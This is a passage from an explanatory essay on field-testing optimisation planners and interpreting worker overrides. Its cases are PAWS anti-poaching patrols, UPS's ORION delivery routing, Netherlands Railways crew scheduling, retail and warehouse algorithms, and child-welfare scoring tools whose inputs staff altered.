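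PAWS applies these penalties as extra kilometres on a path, which count towards a hard daily limit, whereas the nurse-rostering rules add points to a score. Using kilometres makes the weights easier to discuss with practitioners. A ranger may not know how many points a steep hillside is worth, but she can say whether she would walk an extra kilometre to avoid it.

The ridgeline penalty is harder to set because it combines two reasons for staying on the ridge: the walking is easier, and the snares tend to be there. A ridgeline saves a lot of effort in very hilly areas but little in gentler country, so the builders made the discount larger where the ground curves more sharply. However, poachers might move their snares onto the slopes if rangers kept to the ridges. The model cannot represent that response because its poacher chooses a cell, not a spot within it.

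One version of PAWS turned some of what rangers told its builders into a user setting. Patrols on unfamiliar ground spend more effort checking the map, finding water and getting round obstacles, and they may need experienced people. But poachers would soon notice if rangers only went where they had been before. The user therefore sets a range for the probability of taking a route over new ground, and the planner treats that range as a hard constraint.

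### Results from Malaysia

Teams of three to seven rangers used the repaired planner on patrols lasting four or five days. Fang and colleagues compare what they found with an earlier survey of tigers in the same area:

| Patrols | Distance | Signs of people per km | Signs of animals per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PAWS patrols | 130 km | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Parts of PAWS patrols on new ground | 20 km | 1.09 | 0.44 |
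| Earlier tiger survey | 625 km | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Rangers on PAWS patrols found about 50 per cent more signs of people per kilometre than earlier survey teams had. Fang and colleagues warn that this "is not a fair comparison", because the survey teams were looking for tigers, not poachers, but they go on to treat it as evidence that PAWS works. The PAWS figures also come from only about 14 days of walking, at the average of 9.3 km a day, and the rate on new ground is based on about 22 signs. A sign of people could be a discarded lighter or an old camp, and poaching may have changed between the survey and the patrols.

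The builders would have needed to run the old and new planners side by side to show what the new constraints achieved. Even a fair comparison with the survey would not show this. The best evidence is that rangers mostly followed the suggested path on a patrol in August 2015, whereas they had abandoned it in November 2014. Rangers also said that the new routes were easier to follow. The contour lines were not precise enough to map an exact path, so the later map showed a 50-metre buffer around it, which left the rangers room to deal with small obstacles themselves.

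Patrol planners said that the highest-probability routes were close to their own, which suggests that the model had captured much of what they knew. The main benefits may therefore have been saving them work and making patrols less predictable, which a few weeks of patrolling could not test.

The builders left some decisions to the planners. Some rangers are good at long walks on flat ground, while others prefer short, steep ones. The route model has no variable for who is walking, so PAWS gave each route a difficulty estimate and an elevation chart, and a planner matched the route to a team.

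### Later versions

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the planner for parks in Uganda and Cambodia to represent a patrol as a flow through a network of places and times. One unit of flow leaves a ranger post at the start, any flow that enters a cell must leave it, and the unit returns to a post at the end. The planner calculates coverage from these flows, so it can't propose the impossible plan in the four-cell example and no longer needs cutting planes to rule it out.

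This version also handles uncertainty differently. A cell's value is

g(1 − βν),

where g is the predicted chance of detecting poaching, ν is the uncertainty of that prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much uncertainty counts. Take a little-known cell with g = 0.30 and ν = 0.8, and a well-known one with g = 0.20 and ν = 0.1. With β = 0 the planner prefers the first. With β = 0.5 their values are 0.18 and 0.19, so it prefers the second.

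Xu and colleagues chose this penalty because rangers have an incentive to go where they are more certain of finding snares. But predictions tend to be least certain where rangers have rarely been, so the penalty steers patrols away from new ground. The exploration constraint in the earlier version guaranteed some patrols there. With the penalty, the decision about how much new ground a park should explore is hidden in the value of β.

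Xu and colleagues report that accounting for uncertainty increased the detection of snares by 30 per cent on average. They calculated this increase by scoring the plans on the penalised objective, rather than measuring it in the field. A plan that maximises an objective should score at least as well on that objective as any other plan.

The equations of the 2019 route model have no terms for slopes, ridgelines or walking effort, although a modeller could exclude a lake by removing the links between cells. But the field tests did not depend on the model's routes. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, the researchers gave rangers the coordinates of the centres of blocks 3 km wide, and the rangers worked out how to get there. In the first trial, the rangers, who did not know the blocks' risk levels, found poaching in 14 of the 42 cells they searched in high-risk blocks, 5 of 40 in medium-risk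 blocks and none of 36 in low-risk blocks. This is good evidence for the predictions, but the trial did not test whether a planner can write a route that rangers would follow.

A constraint can also depend on the time of year. In Srepok, many rivers can be crossed only in the dry season. After talking to rangers, the researchers made separate predictions for the wet and dry seasons. The predicted risk was higher in the north in the dry season and in the south in the wet season, which matched what the rangers knew about where people could go.

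Two of the researchers, Lily Xu and Milind Tambe, rode with the Srepok rangers on motorbikes in 2019. According to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020), they learned that rangers rarely keep to a single path and instead follow clues such as trampled grass. An exact route was therefore unrealistic, since it would stop rangers from following clues that appeared after the planner ran. The rangers also camped on multi-day patrols, so the researchers decided the recommendations should include campsites with running water.

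At that point, the risk maps were ready for general release, but the route planner was not. The maps were due to reach parks through SMART, a program rangers around the world use to record patrols. Microsoft's *Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS)*, an information sheet, says rangers can follow the generated routes or choose their own from a map of likely poaching sites. A ranger who chooses her own route can take account of water, slopes and trampled grass without anyone having to write them down. But she also has to plan the patrols herself, and her habits may make them easier for poachers to predict.

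*Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a related model that expresses a social constraint mathematically. In north-east China, where Gurumurthy and colleagues had used ranger questionnaires, villagers also patrol for snares. Each villager is often willing to cover only one fixed area all season, because that makes it easier to plan other daily work, whereas professional rangers change areas from week to week. The model therefore allows any amount of ranger effort in an area, including a fraction, but requires a whole number of villagers. If two villagers are available for three areas, for example, one area has to rely on rangers. The whole-number requirement made the standard formulation much harder to solve, so the researchers had to devise a faster algorithm. Their case study used data from a tiger habitat, and they planned to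 work with the local forest bureau on future patrols.

PAWS researchers have also had to adapt the software to other kinds of crime. When they joined rangers at a reserve in Belize, they found illegal logging and hunting with guns but no snares, according to SMART, the partnership that runs the software. PAWS had predicted snares well, and the researchers said the reserve posed a whole new set of challenges.

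It is hard to tell how many parks use PAWS today. USC Viterbi's *AI is for Animals* quoted a forecast of 300 to 600 sanctuaries by the end of 2020, and SciTechDaily later quoted Tambe as saying the software was available to hundreds of national parks. Neither figure measures how many parks plan their patrols with PAWS or how many follow its routes.

The same group's newest work, *Generative AI Against Poaching* by Kong, Wang and colleagues, presents a model that forecasts poaching more accurately than earlier ones on records from two Ugandan parks. They plan pilots in Uganda and Nigeria, and will add the model to SMART if the results are conclusive. But Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that SMART, which about 1,200 sites use, will be phased out as its developers move its functions into a new platform called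 SERCA. The developers expected the rollout to begin before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether PAWS will also move to SERCA.

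## Testing plans with the people who carry them out

PAWS's builders found out about lakes and steep slopes within days of sending rangers out with a route. The delivery company UPS took much longer to get its planner working on the road. ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) gives each of the company's 55,000 American drivers an order for the day's stops, typically 140 to 160. The first version saved money in laboratory tests, but drivers could not have used it. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of what went wrong and how its writers fixed it. They all worked for UPS, so drivers' and union accounts are a useful check on theirs.

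### The version that failed on the road

From the 1970s, UPS engineers drew a "base route" through each district, a fixed path along every street that kept travel time down, reached businesses early and avoided congestion. Loaders shelved packages in the van in the same order, so the next one was within reach. Drivers followed the base route only roughly. Many streets had no deliveries on a given day, and the route didn't account for the delivery times promised for some packages, so UPS taught drivers to use their judgement.

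ORION's builders started from the travelling salesman problem with time windows, a standard mathematical problem of finding the cheapest order in which to visit a set of places, arriving at each within its permitted hours. The planner had to be very fast, because a van leaves as soon as it is loaded, and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS about $15 million a year. The builders therefore used search methods that find a good route quickly without proving that it is the best.

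To test the routes, a team from engineering, operations research and delivery operations loaded a real day's stops onto a tablet. They followed the planner's order in a car, pretending to serve each customer. After every stop, the program updated the remaining arrival times and planned a new route if a delay had made the old one impossible. After several months and many improvements, the team concluded that drivers would not be able to use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to show that the project could work or close it.

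Holland and colleagues trace the failure to several causes. The order of stops changed from day to day, but drivers relied on a regular pattern, for example to avoid being near a school when the children came out. The packages were still shelved in the old order, so drivers would have had to hunt for them at each stop. The model accounted for driving to a customer but not for searching the van.

The planner also left many business deliveries until late in the day, so that the driver could deliver and collect packages in one visit. This was cheaper, but businesses expected their deliveries early. Trying to fix this by giving every business a deadline proved difficult and caused other problems. Finally, errors in the maps put some customers in the wrong place and made the model's estimates for some journeys much too long or too short.

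BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study based on interviews with UPS staff, adds that the developers first tried to follow the company's established rules. They got "drivable" routes only after re-examining what good drivers did. Lipsky found the same gap between official rules and actual work in welfare offices.

### Working out what a good route is

UPS had delivered packages for about a century but had few rules defining a good route. The project team disagreed about how to proceed. The operations researchers saw a travelling salesman problem, while the industrial engineers judged each route by the company's current methods. Everyone wanted some consistency from day to day, but nobody could define it precisely, and progress stopped.

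The team started making progress again by building routes by hand in a computer game. The player picks the next customer, and the program works out the best way to serve the rest and shows the total cost. The team spent months on a single route from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, using several days of real deliveries, and later added a few more. They learned that the planner needed to take account of the base route.

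They did this by giving each customer a range of usual positions in the day's delivery sequence. The program used past delivery records to work out where each customer would have come if the driver had strictly followed the base route. A customer might be third on a quiet day and tenth on a busy one, which gives a range of 3 to 10. The ranges therefore came from the engineers' base route and the daily pattern of orders, not from the routes drivers actually chose.

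The ranges are soft constraints. If customer i comes at position pᵢ and has a usual range from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, the planner adds

aᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − pᵢ) + bᵢ max(0, pᵢ − Uᵢ)

to the cost of the route, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the penalties for each place too early or too late. Suppose the customer with a range of 3 to 10 has a penalty of $2 a place (an invented figure). Moving her to 14th would cost $8 in penalties, so the planner will do it if that saves $12 of driving but not if it saves $5. Local dispatchers can change the ranges. Before Christmas, when vans are very full, they may need to keep the route close to the base route.

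This captured a lot of tacit knowledge. Nobody had to write rules for schools, business hours or the order of the shelves, because the base route already reflected much of it. But it could also preserve outdated habits, since the ranges don't record why a customer usually comes third.

The team dealt with safety separately. The cheapest route along a busy street may zigzag between the two sides, but UPS trains drivers to finish one side before starting the other. So when calculating routes, the team penalized trips between customers that involved a zigzag or a left turn on a busy street. In countries that drive on the right, a left turn crosses oncoming traffic.

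### From one van to 55,000

The second version did well in a demonstration ride in October 2007, after about ten months of work. In 2008 UPS tried it on every route at a depot of about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania. Because the test covered the whole depot, UPS could see whether one route had improved only because another had got worse. At first the overall results did not improve. The planner brought clear savings only after UPS brought in more people to correct the maps and company data, rehearse the routes, and train drivers and managers.

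| Year | Stage | Drivers using ORION |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Trial at one depot | 21 |
| 2009 | Two more depots | 68 |
| 2010–2011 | Eight more depots | 268 |
| 2012 | Wider use of the prototype | 1,697 |
| 2013 | | 7,150 |
| 2014 | Launch of the fully integrated system | 20,094 |
| 2015 | | 38,456 |
| 2016 | Expected completion in the US | 55,000 |

According to Trellis, a sustainability news site, UPS challenged senior drivers to "beat the computer" during the trials, and their attempts helped identify more business rules. A driver who beats the planner has either found a cheaper route that the search missed or used something the model doesn't contain. Either way, the builders have a specific route to examine.

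UPS first estimated that preparing the data for each route would take one person 17 days, much of it spent correcting the map. Better tools, which used GPS records from the vans and the drivers' handheld computers, cut this to six days. Across 55,000 routes, that reduced the work from about 935,000 days to 330,000. By the end, 700 people were deploying ORION full time. Holland and colleagues put the total cost at $295 million, and BSR reports that testing and deployment made up more than three quarters of the project's cost.

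### Habits worth dropping

During the 2007 demonstration, the vice president for industrial engineering stopped the ride halfway and asked whether UPS had spent years telling drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. In some respects it had, since Holland and colleagues report that ORION's changes to the base route are better on average than drivers' own. ORION saves money mainly by making small detours from the base route and cutting repeat visits to the same neighbourhood. In one example, it shortened a route by 30 miles.

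Drivers particularly disliked passing a house where they still had a delivery to make. Jack Levis, who led the project, explained to Chiappinelli in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that making those stops straight away can cause bigger delays later. Suppose a driver has 15 minutes to reach an office ten minutes away, with three three-minute deliveries on the way. If she makes all three, she reaches the office four minutes late. If she will be coming back along the same road anyway, she can make them then and lose almost no time.

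But drivers' habit of stopping at every house on the way is sometimes right. An anonymous drivers' guide, *mistakes to look for in orion*, criticises ORION for skipping stops on rural dead-end roads, where the house numbers may face only traffic going in, so the driver can't read them on the way back. ORION may also schedule two stops for neighbours who could both be served from one. A builder therefore needs to know what makes the habit useful on some roads and wasteful on others before deciding whether to keep it.

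UPS can use its own figures to decide when a driver should keep to the order of the shelves. Levis told Transport Topics (*UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*) that cutting one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million a year and cutting one minute is worth $14.6 million, so a mile is worth about 3.4 minutes. If keeping to the shelf order adds two miles but saves ten minutes of searching, the driver should keep to it, because two miles are worth only about seven minutes.

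The company's savings depend heavily on mileage. UPS expected ORION to cut driving by 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day. At Levis's price, that is worth roughly $360 million, near the middle of the official forecast of $300–400 million. A finance unit with no stake in the project checked the estimates, but it was still part of UPS, and Holland and colleagues do not describe a controlled comparison between ORION and drivers' own routes. Some of the gain may have come from better maps or from dispatchers sharing out packages more accurately. Holland and colleagues also concede that ORION "misses many elements that a human would easily notice" and that some drivers can beat it.

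### What drivers reported

TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters, the drivers' union, collected early complaints in *Meet ORION* (2014). Some drivers had instructions to deliver to both sides of a divided road that they couldn't cross, or to go the wrong way down a one-way street. These look like map errors, and TDU expected UPS to fix some of them. Another complaint was about the load, because on many routes the driver has to deliver some bulky packages early to make room to move in the van. A planner that treats the van's load as a list of addresses can't represent this.

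The drivers' guide describes similar faults in more detail. If a customer had often accepted packages at work as a favour to UPS, ORION might have recorded her workplace as her address, sometimes miles from her home. That location was accurate on the days when UPS collected the data but wrong when she was on holiday or changed jobs. The guide also says that ORION mixes up the order of streets even when this saves no mileage, so drivers have to search through the load. It suggests marking some streets as one-way on the map to force ORION back to the usual order. The position ranges had evidently not solved the loading problem for these drivers.

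Other drivers liked ORION. *'ORION' delivers success for UPS* (INFORMS, 2016) describes a company video in which a driver says he can now concentrate on safety and his customers, and makes 115 to 118 stops in the time he used to need for 110. UPS chose him for the video, just as the union group chose its complaints, so neither source shows how common these experiences were.

Many of the objections were about control. Labor Notes' *Harassment an Issue in UPS Bargaining, as Big Brown Becomes Big Brother* (2013) quotes stewards who said managers searched drivers' tracking data for faults. The Nation's *These Workers Have a New Demand* reports that all ten current and former drivers interviewed felt watched, and that workers feared ORION would make their jobs less skilled and make them easier to replace. Most of these complaints concern the existing tracking system, since ORION had not yet reached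 many of these workers, but they affect how the workers would respond to a test of ORION.

UPS told Transport Topics that it encouraged drivers to use their own judgement when they could improve on the route. Levis also told Chiappinelli that UPS measured drivers on whether they followed the system's solution or overrode it. According to TDU, the target was to follow the route 85 per cent of the time, and managers called in drivers who fell short. A driver under that pressure may follow a bad route and say nothing, and the system's builders would mistake her silence for approval.

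### Dutch train crews and the "Church Circles"

Unlike ORION's first routes, which were unworkable, the disputed crew schedules at Netherlands Railways (NS) were ones that staff could carry out but did not want to. NS had more than 6,500 drivers and conductors at 29 depots. In 2001 it planned to keep each crew on fewer routes and, in principle, let them change trains only at their meal break. The plan was meant to improve punctuality, because when crews switch trains often, one late train delays the next. Staff called the new duties "Church Circles", after a Dutch phrase for a short trip round the neighbourhood.

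Eurofound's *wildcat strikes against railway organisation plan* (2000) reports unofficial strikes against the plan the previous September. Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues (2004), in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways*, say that the unions had helped develop the new duties and that no obstacles seemed to remain. But when staff saw the details early in 2001, they were so unhappy that strikes followed. As in Boston, agreement on the aims did not prevent opposition to the actual timetable.

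The main complaint was monotony. Conductors also objected that a few depots would have to handle most of the aggressive passengers, and some staff suspected that NS was preparing to privatise unprofitable lines. NS had modelled the crews' working hours and breaks but not how varied or unpleasant their days would be. More information would not have removed the whole conflict. Jonkhoff (2001), writing in a Dutch economics journal during the dispute, judged that the plan would make train staff worse off and management and passengers better off.

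An agreement in April 2001 allowed the Church Circles to go ahead that June and the works council, which represents employees, to develop an alternative. The council's consultants talked with 700 people from all the depots. They then picked 300 staff at random and divided them into four groups of 75. The groups met for several two-day conferences. Random selection made it less likely that they would contain only the angriest or most confident people.

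Between meetings, analysts turned the groups' suggestions into settings for TURNI, the planner that had also produced the Church Circles. They compared the resulting schedules on the number of duties, the number of changes between trains, and the variety of routes and trains at each depot. After hundreds of runs, they narrowed the suggestions to five main options. In May 2002 the works council chose one called "Sharing Sweet & Sour", and management accepted it after more negotiation. The sweet work was varied routes and Intercity trains, and the sour work was old trains and lines with a lot of aggression.

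### Turning variety and fairness into constraints

To measure monotony, the analysts divided the network into routes and gave each duty, meaning one day's work, a repetition score:

r = number of routes in the duty ÷ number of different routes in it.

A driver who covers one line six times scores 6, and a driver who covers three lines twice each scores 2. The average over all duties had to be below 2.7, and the average at each depot below 3.0. Each depot also had a minimum number of routes and a maximum share of work on lines with a lot of aggression. Other rules limited how much the shares could vary between depots.

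TURNI builds a schedule by choosing from a huge number of possible duties. It mainly minimises the number of duties used, while covering each train trip with at least one. A typical weekday has about 14,000 trips and 1,000 duties for drivers alone.

An average is awkward to include because the planner doesn't know in advance how many duties a depot will have. Abbink and colleagues show how to get round this for average working hours, and the same method works for repetition. For each depot, the constraint becomes

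Σ (r_d − 3)x_d ≤ 0,

where the sum covers that depot's duties. A duty with a score of 4 adds 1 to the total, one with 2.5 subtracts 0.5, and one with 2 subtracts 1. A depot with these three duties has a total of −0.5, so it satisfies the constraint. (The real rule asks for an average strictly below 3, which makes little practical difference.)

Even with this rule, the depot in the example still has one very repetitive duty, and the rule does not determine who works it or how often. Rostering, which assigns duties to people, has to prevent the same driver from getting it every week.

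Before the new rules, the Hague depot did all the work on the line through Zoetermeer, where aggression was common. Under the new rules, depots as far away as Heerlen and Venlo shared that work. Crews in The Hague were pleased, but crews elsewhere had to deal with passengers they had previously avoided. The variety rule added a missing constraint, but sharing the work on this line settled a conflict between depots and left some of them worse off.

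### What the railway gained

NS introduced the rules in December 2002. For the 2004 timetable, work rose by 3.2 per cent but the number of duties rose by only 1.2 per cent, a saving of about 2 per cent, or more than $7 million a year. Management gave up part of this saving to make the schedules more acceptable, which left an estimated $4.8 million. The saving is measured against 2003, when the new rules already applied, so it does not show that the new rules were cheaper than the Church Circles.

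Average punctuality rose gradually from about 80 to 85 per cent, counting trains up to three minutes late as on time. Abbink and colleagues note that newer trains and better track maintenance helped. Some of them worked for the railway, the maker of TURNI or one of the consultancies, so they had an interest in the result. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the more varied duties seriously harmed punctuality, and avoiding such harm was the main argument for the Church Circles.

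Traffic controllers were less happy. They found it harder to reorganise crews after a serious disruption because the new duties were more complicated. The 700 discussions and the conferences were with drivers and conductors, who would work the duties on a normal day. Nothing in the published account suggests that the planners measured how difficult it would be for controllers to change those duties during a disruption.

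The rules were still in use two decades later, when van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022) studied how to share work fairly under them. But the original complaint came back in a later dispute. IamExpat's *NS reduced service due to strike* reports that union members objected to short, monotonous fixed routes and used the same nickname for them.

### A field test before launch

These cases suggest testing a plan in four stages, starting where mistakes do the least harm. Nobody has evaluated this exact sequence, and the time needed would depend on the job.

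| What to run | Whom to watch | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for about 20 past days, including some very bad ones | Practitioners who worked those days and can compare the plan with what happened | They have stopped raising new objections |
| A rehearsal of one day's plan, with no customers depending on it | A practitioner, with the builder beside her | She can finish the day safely and on time |
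| Real work by a few volunteers for several weeks | The volunteers, and anyone who prepares their work or deals with the consequences | The builders have repaired every serious fault |
| Everyone at one site, alternating between the old and new plans | Experienced staff, newcomers and relief workers | The gains continue after the builders have left |

The second column would include loaders and dispatchers at UPS and traffic controllers on the railway. Relief workers are useful for testing a plan because they don't know the local arrangements. If the plan works only when the regular driver follows it, she is probably correcting it from memory.

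For each departure from the plan, the builder should record what the plan proposed, what the practitioner did and why, and roughly what each choice cost. For example, a driver might serve stop 44 before stop 41 because the package for 41 was behind a refrigerator. UPS had a good tool for this, which let staff press a key to send a route and their questions to the operations research group. The group analysed the problem and replied. Managers should not use these records to discipline anyone, and during the test they should not set a target for following the plan.

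Most departures will need one of the repairs already described, such as correcting the data, adding a constraint or changing a weight. If the practitioner can give no reason beyond habit, the builder can ask her to work both ways on similar days and compare the time, distance, errors and strain. They should agree beforehand how much each measure counts. The builder should also ask what the habit used to prevent, because a precaution against a rare accident will look wasteful on almost every day of a short trial.

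To find out whether the new plan is better overall, the builder can toss a coin to decide which plan each practitioner starts with, then switch her between the old and new plans every week or two. Comparing each practitioner's results under the two plans removes most of the effect of some routes being harder than others. The builder should treat the first few days on the new plan as practice and leave them out of the comparison, since even a good plan may be slow while it is unfamiliar.

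The test should stop at once if a plan tells somebody to do something dangerous or illegal. For other faults, the builder can pause, repair the model and restart the current stage. It is harder to decide when to end the test, but statistics offers a rule of thumb. If n typical days pass without a new kind of fault, one can be about 95 per cent confident that such faults occur on fewer than 3/n of days. After 60 clean days on one driver's route, a fault could still occur on up to one day in 20. Reducing that limit to one day in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean days, or 150 working days at a depot with 20 drivers. Even at that rate, 55,000 drivers could have 55 faults a day between them.

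The rule works only if the test days resemble later days. A trial in March is a poor guide to December, when UPS may handle twice its normal volume, so a planner that passes in spring needs another test before Christmas. A short trial can also miss boredom, which builds up slowly. Dutch crews could probably have worked the Church Circles for a fortnight without much trouble, so the builder should ask practitioners whether they would accept the plan for a year.

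UPS required each depot to maintain a set level of improvement for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on. BSR reports that early in the rollout, performance still dropped sharply at some sites after the team left. It blames managers for continuing to judge drivers against their own past results instead of the best available route. Drivers may also have gone back to routes they preferred. The builders should therefore return after a month or two, unannounced if staff have agreed to that in advance, and check which plan people are following.

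## Reading overrides and workarounds after deployment

Builders who return a few months after launch will usually find that workers are not following every plan. Some workers openly override a recommendation by doing something else, which lets builders compare the plan with what was done. Others use a workaround. They appear to comply but change the system's inputs, or the way they use it, to get a different result, so builders may have only false data to examine.

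Some departures from the plan should not be built into the model. Suppose the planner recommends visiting family B, and the caseworker visits D instead. She may know that B is in hospital. She may want to see D before a court hearing, which matters to the agency although nobody put it in the objective. She may always visit D on Tuesdays, for a reason that stopped applying years ago. She may be prejudiced against people like B. Or she may choose D because it is Friday afternoon and D lives near her home. The agency's records would show the same swap in all five cases, so the builder has to look at many departures together to guess the reason, and then check that guess.

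| Cause | Pattern across many departures | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Colleagues who know the fact make the same change | Give the planner the fact and see whether the changes stop |
| Missing aim | The changes lower the official score but bring some other benefit | Ask whoever sets the aims whether the benefit is worth the loss |
| Bad habit | The change continues after its reason has gone | Compare results with and without it on similar days |
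| Bias | Similar cases get different treatment depending on race, income or neighbourhood | Compare matched cases, or have a colleague decide without those details |
| Self-interest | The changes follow somebody's pay, workload or finishing time | Ask someone with nothing to gain to decide a sample of the same cases |

Several causes can be at work in one decision, as two studies of ordinary commercial work show.

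### Store orders and warehouse boxes

A supermarket chain's ordering system recommended how much of each product store managers should order and when. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) compared these recommendations with the managers' actual orders for 19,417 product-store combinations across five stores. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. The system did not account for the work of handling goods in the store or the extra sales that come from keeping products in stock.

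An invented example shows how this can make a sensible change look wasteful. Staff can shelve 100 cases a day in normal hours, and the system recommends 60 cases for Thursday and 140 for Friday. The manager moves 40 of Friday's cases to Thursday. Keeping them a day longer costs £2, but shelving them on Friday would have cost £60 in overtime. The system's objective includes the £2 but not the overtime.

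Managers also have a selfish reason to want a quiet Friday, but the size of their changes depended on product features such as case size relative to daily demand and shelf space. These features matter more to someone trying to control handling work and stock than to someone who only wants an easier day. Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes (discussed in the next section). It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same stock. The managers had therefore noticed a real problem that the system didn't account for, but had not found the best way to reduce it.

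At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm told warehouse workers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and that this made packing slower. Sometimes the worker had information that the algorithm lacked (for example, a coat may squash into less space than its listed dimensions suggest). At other times the instructions were too fiddly, and the worker could not or would not follow them exactly.

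The researchers revised the algorithm to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and to change the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The time saved is better evidence of improvement than the drop in box changes, since an algorithm could also reduce box changes by prescribing huge boxes for everything.

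The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the revised algorithm predicts what workers will do whether or not they have a good reason, so the same method could accommodate a bad habit just as easily. That may be harmless when the result is a slightly larger box, but it would be much more serious in child welfare.

### The care scores that caseworkers changed

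A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 American states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. The two tools described below score children and do not search for plans, so they are not strictly planners. But they turn what people know about a family into numbers that affect decisions, and staff departed from both.

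One of them was in use at an agency that looks after about 1,300 children from 900 families under a state contract. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes research done there from August 2019 to March 2020. The lead researcher observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff, including case managers, supervisors and a therapist. His later summary, *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023), places the agency in Milwaukee, Wisconsin.

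State law required caseworkers to complete an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). They completed it within 30 days of a child's entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. CANS was originally a way to communicate a child's needs and plan services. The state also used it to set payments to foster parents, reasoning that children with greater mental health needs take more time and money to look after. Seventeen of the 20 staff quickly recognised it as the "rate-setting tool".

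The payment formula penalised success. If foster parents took a child to therapy and helped her settle, her scores improved and their payment fell. CANS also left out much of what staff had to deal with:

- **Needs that come and go.** The assessment covered behaviour over the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays and needed care day and night, so a foster parent had to give up a job. In other months there was nothing to enter.
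- **The risk of losing the home.** Basic payments were low, and some foster parents gave notice because they could not afford to continue. Another move can harm a child, so caseworkers put keeping the placement first.
- **Shortages.** CANS recommended a level of foster care, but the agency often had no suitable home at that level.
- **Time.** A proper assessment takes hours and includes interviews with teachers and others who know the child. Caseworkers with heavy caseloads talked only to the foster parents, whose income depended on the answers. The caseworkers' own performance ratings depended on submitting the form on time.

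When foster parents objected to a payment, caseworkers changed the scores, entering more severe needs until the formula produced a higher payment. Eighteen of the 20 staff acknowledged the practice, and ten said that new caseworkers learned it from colleagues and experience. Eight did not consider the resulting decisions unethical or unsound, because they saw the practice as how the system worked.

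Several of the causes in the table apply here. Foster parents gained money, and caseworkers avoided an argument and met their deadline. But the agency also had a legitimate aim that the formula ignored, which was keeping children in stable homes. If the state had simply audited the scores and punished exaggeration, some children might have lost their homes. Better data cannot settle whether the state should pay more, because that is partly a conflict over whose aims count.

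Staff could already request an "exceptional rate" to cover costs such as transport, therapy and activities, instead of changing a score. But this took longer and needed a supervisor's approval, and one supervisor said people were unlikely even to think of it until they were filling in a form due the next day. Few people will use an official way to depart from a system if it takes more work than falsifying the inputs.

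The false scores also affected decisions unrelated to money. CANS led to referrals for services, so an exaggerated problem could send a child to unnecessary therapy. A case manager described a therapist asking a child why he was so sad, and the child replying that he wasn't. The agency had also begun using the scores to track children's mental health, so a change in a score might reflect only a negotiation over payment.

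Separating the payment from the assessment would remove the main reason to exaggerate. The agency had some experience of this with 7ei, a tool teams used to discuss seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and the caregiver's capacity. The leaders had refused to combine the seven into one index because they thought people were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single measure. Most staff liked 7ei, but it set no payments, so nobody had much to gain by falsifying it. Its popularity therefore does not show that it would have worked as a payment formula.

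Saxena and colleagues relied on observation and what staff told them. That is good evidence that the practice was common knowledge at this agency, but it cannot show how many scores were false or how far off they were.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made it possible to check whether staff noticed a tool's mistakes. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers the details and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have seen a score from 1 to 20 that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records such as earlier welfare cases, criminal history and use of public mental health services.

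For each child, the first version predicted the chance of being reported again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the chance of entering foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw the higher of the two scores, or the highest for any child if the report covered several. A foster-care score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory" screen-in, which only a supervisor could override.

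For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most of these scores were still close to correct, but others were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They studied 11,802 reports, leaving out those where the law or an open investigation gave staff no choice.

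Staff took the tool into account. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices moved closer to its scores. Of the reports that the correct score would have made mandatory to screen in, they screened in 58 per cent before and 71 per cent after.

Staff did not follow the tool blindly either. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 per cent of those in the second. Staff also screened in 66 per cent of all reports marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

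These departures look like responses to facts the tool was missing. Staff had heard the call and could open the family's full records, including the histories that the tool had read as zeros. But they still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory mark. Outside the highest scores, they were also much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

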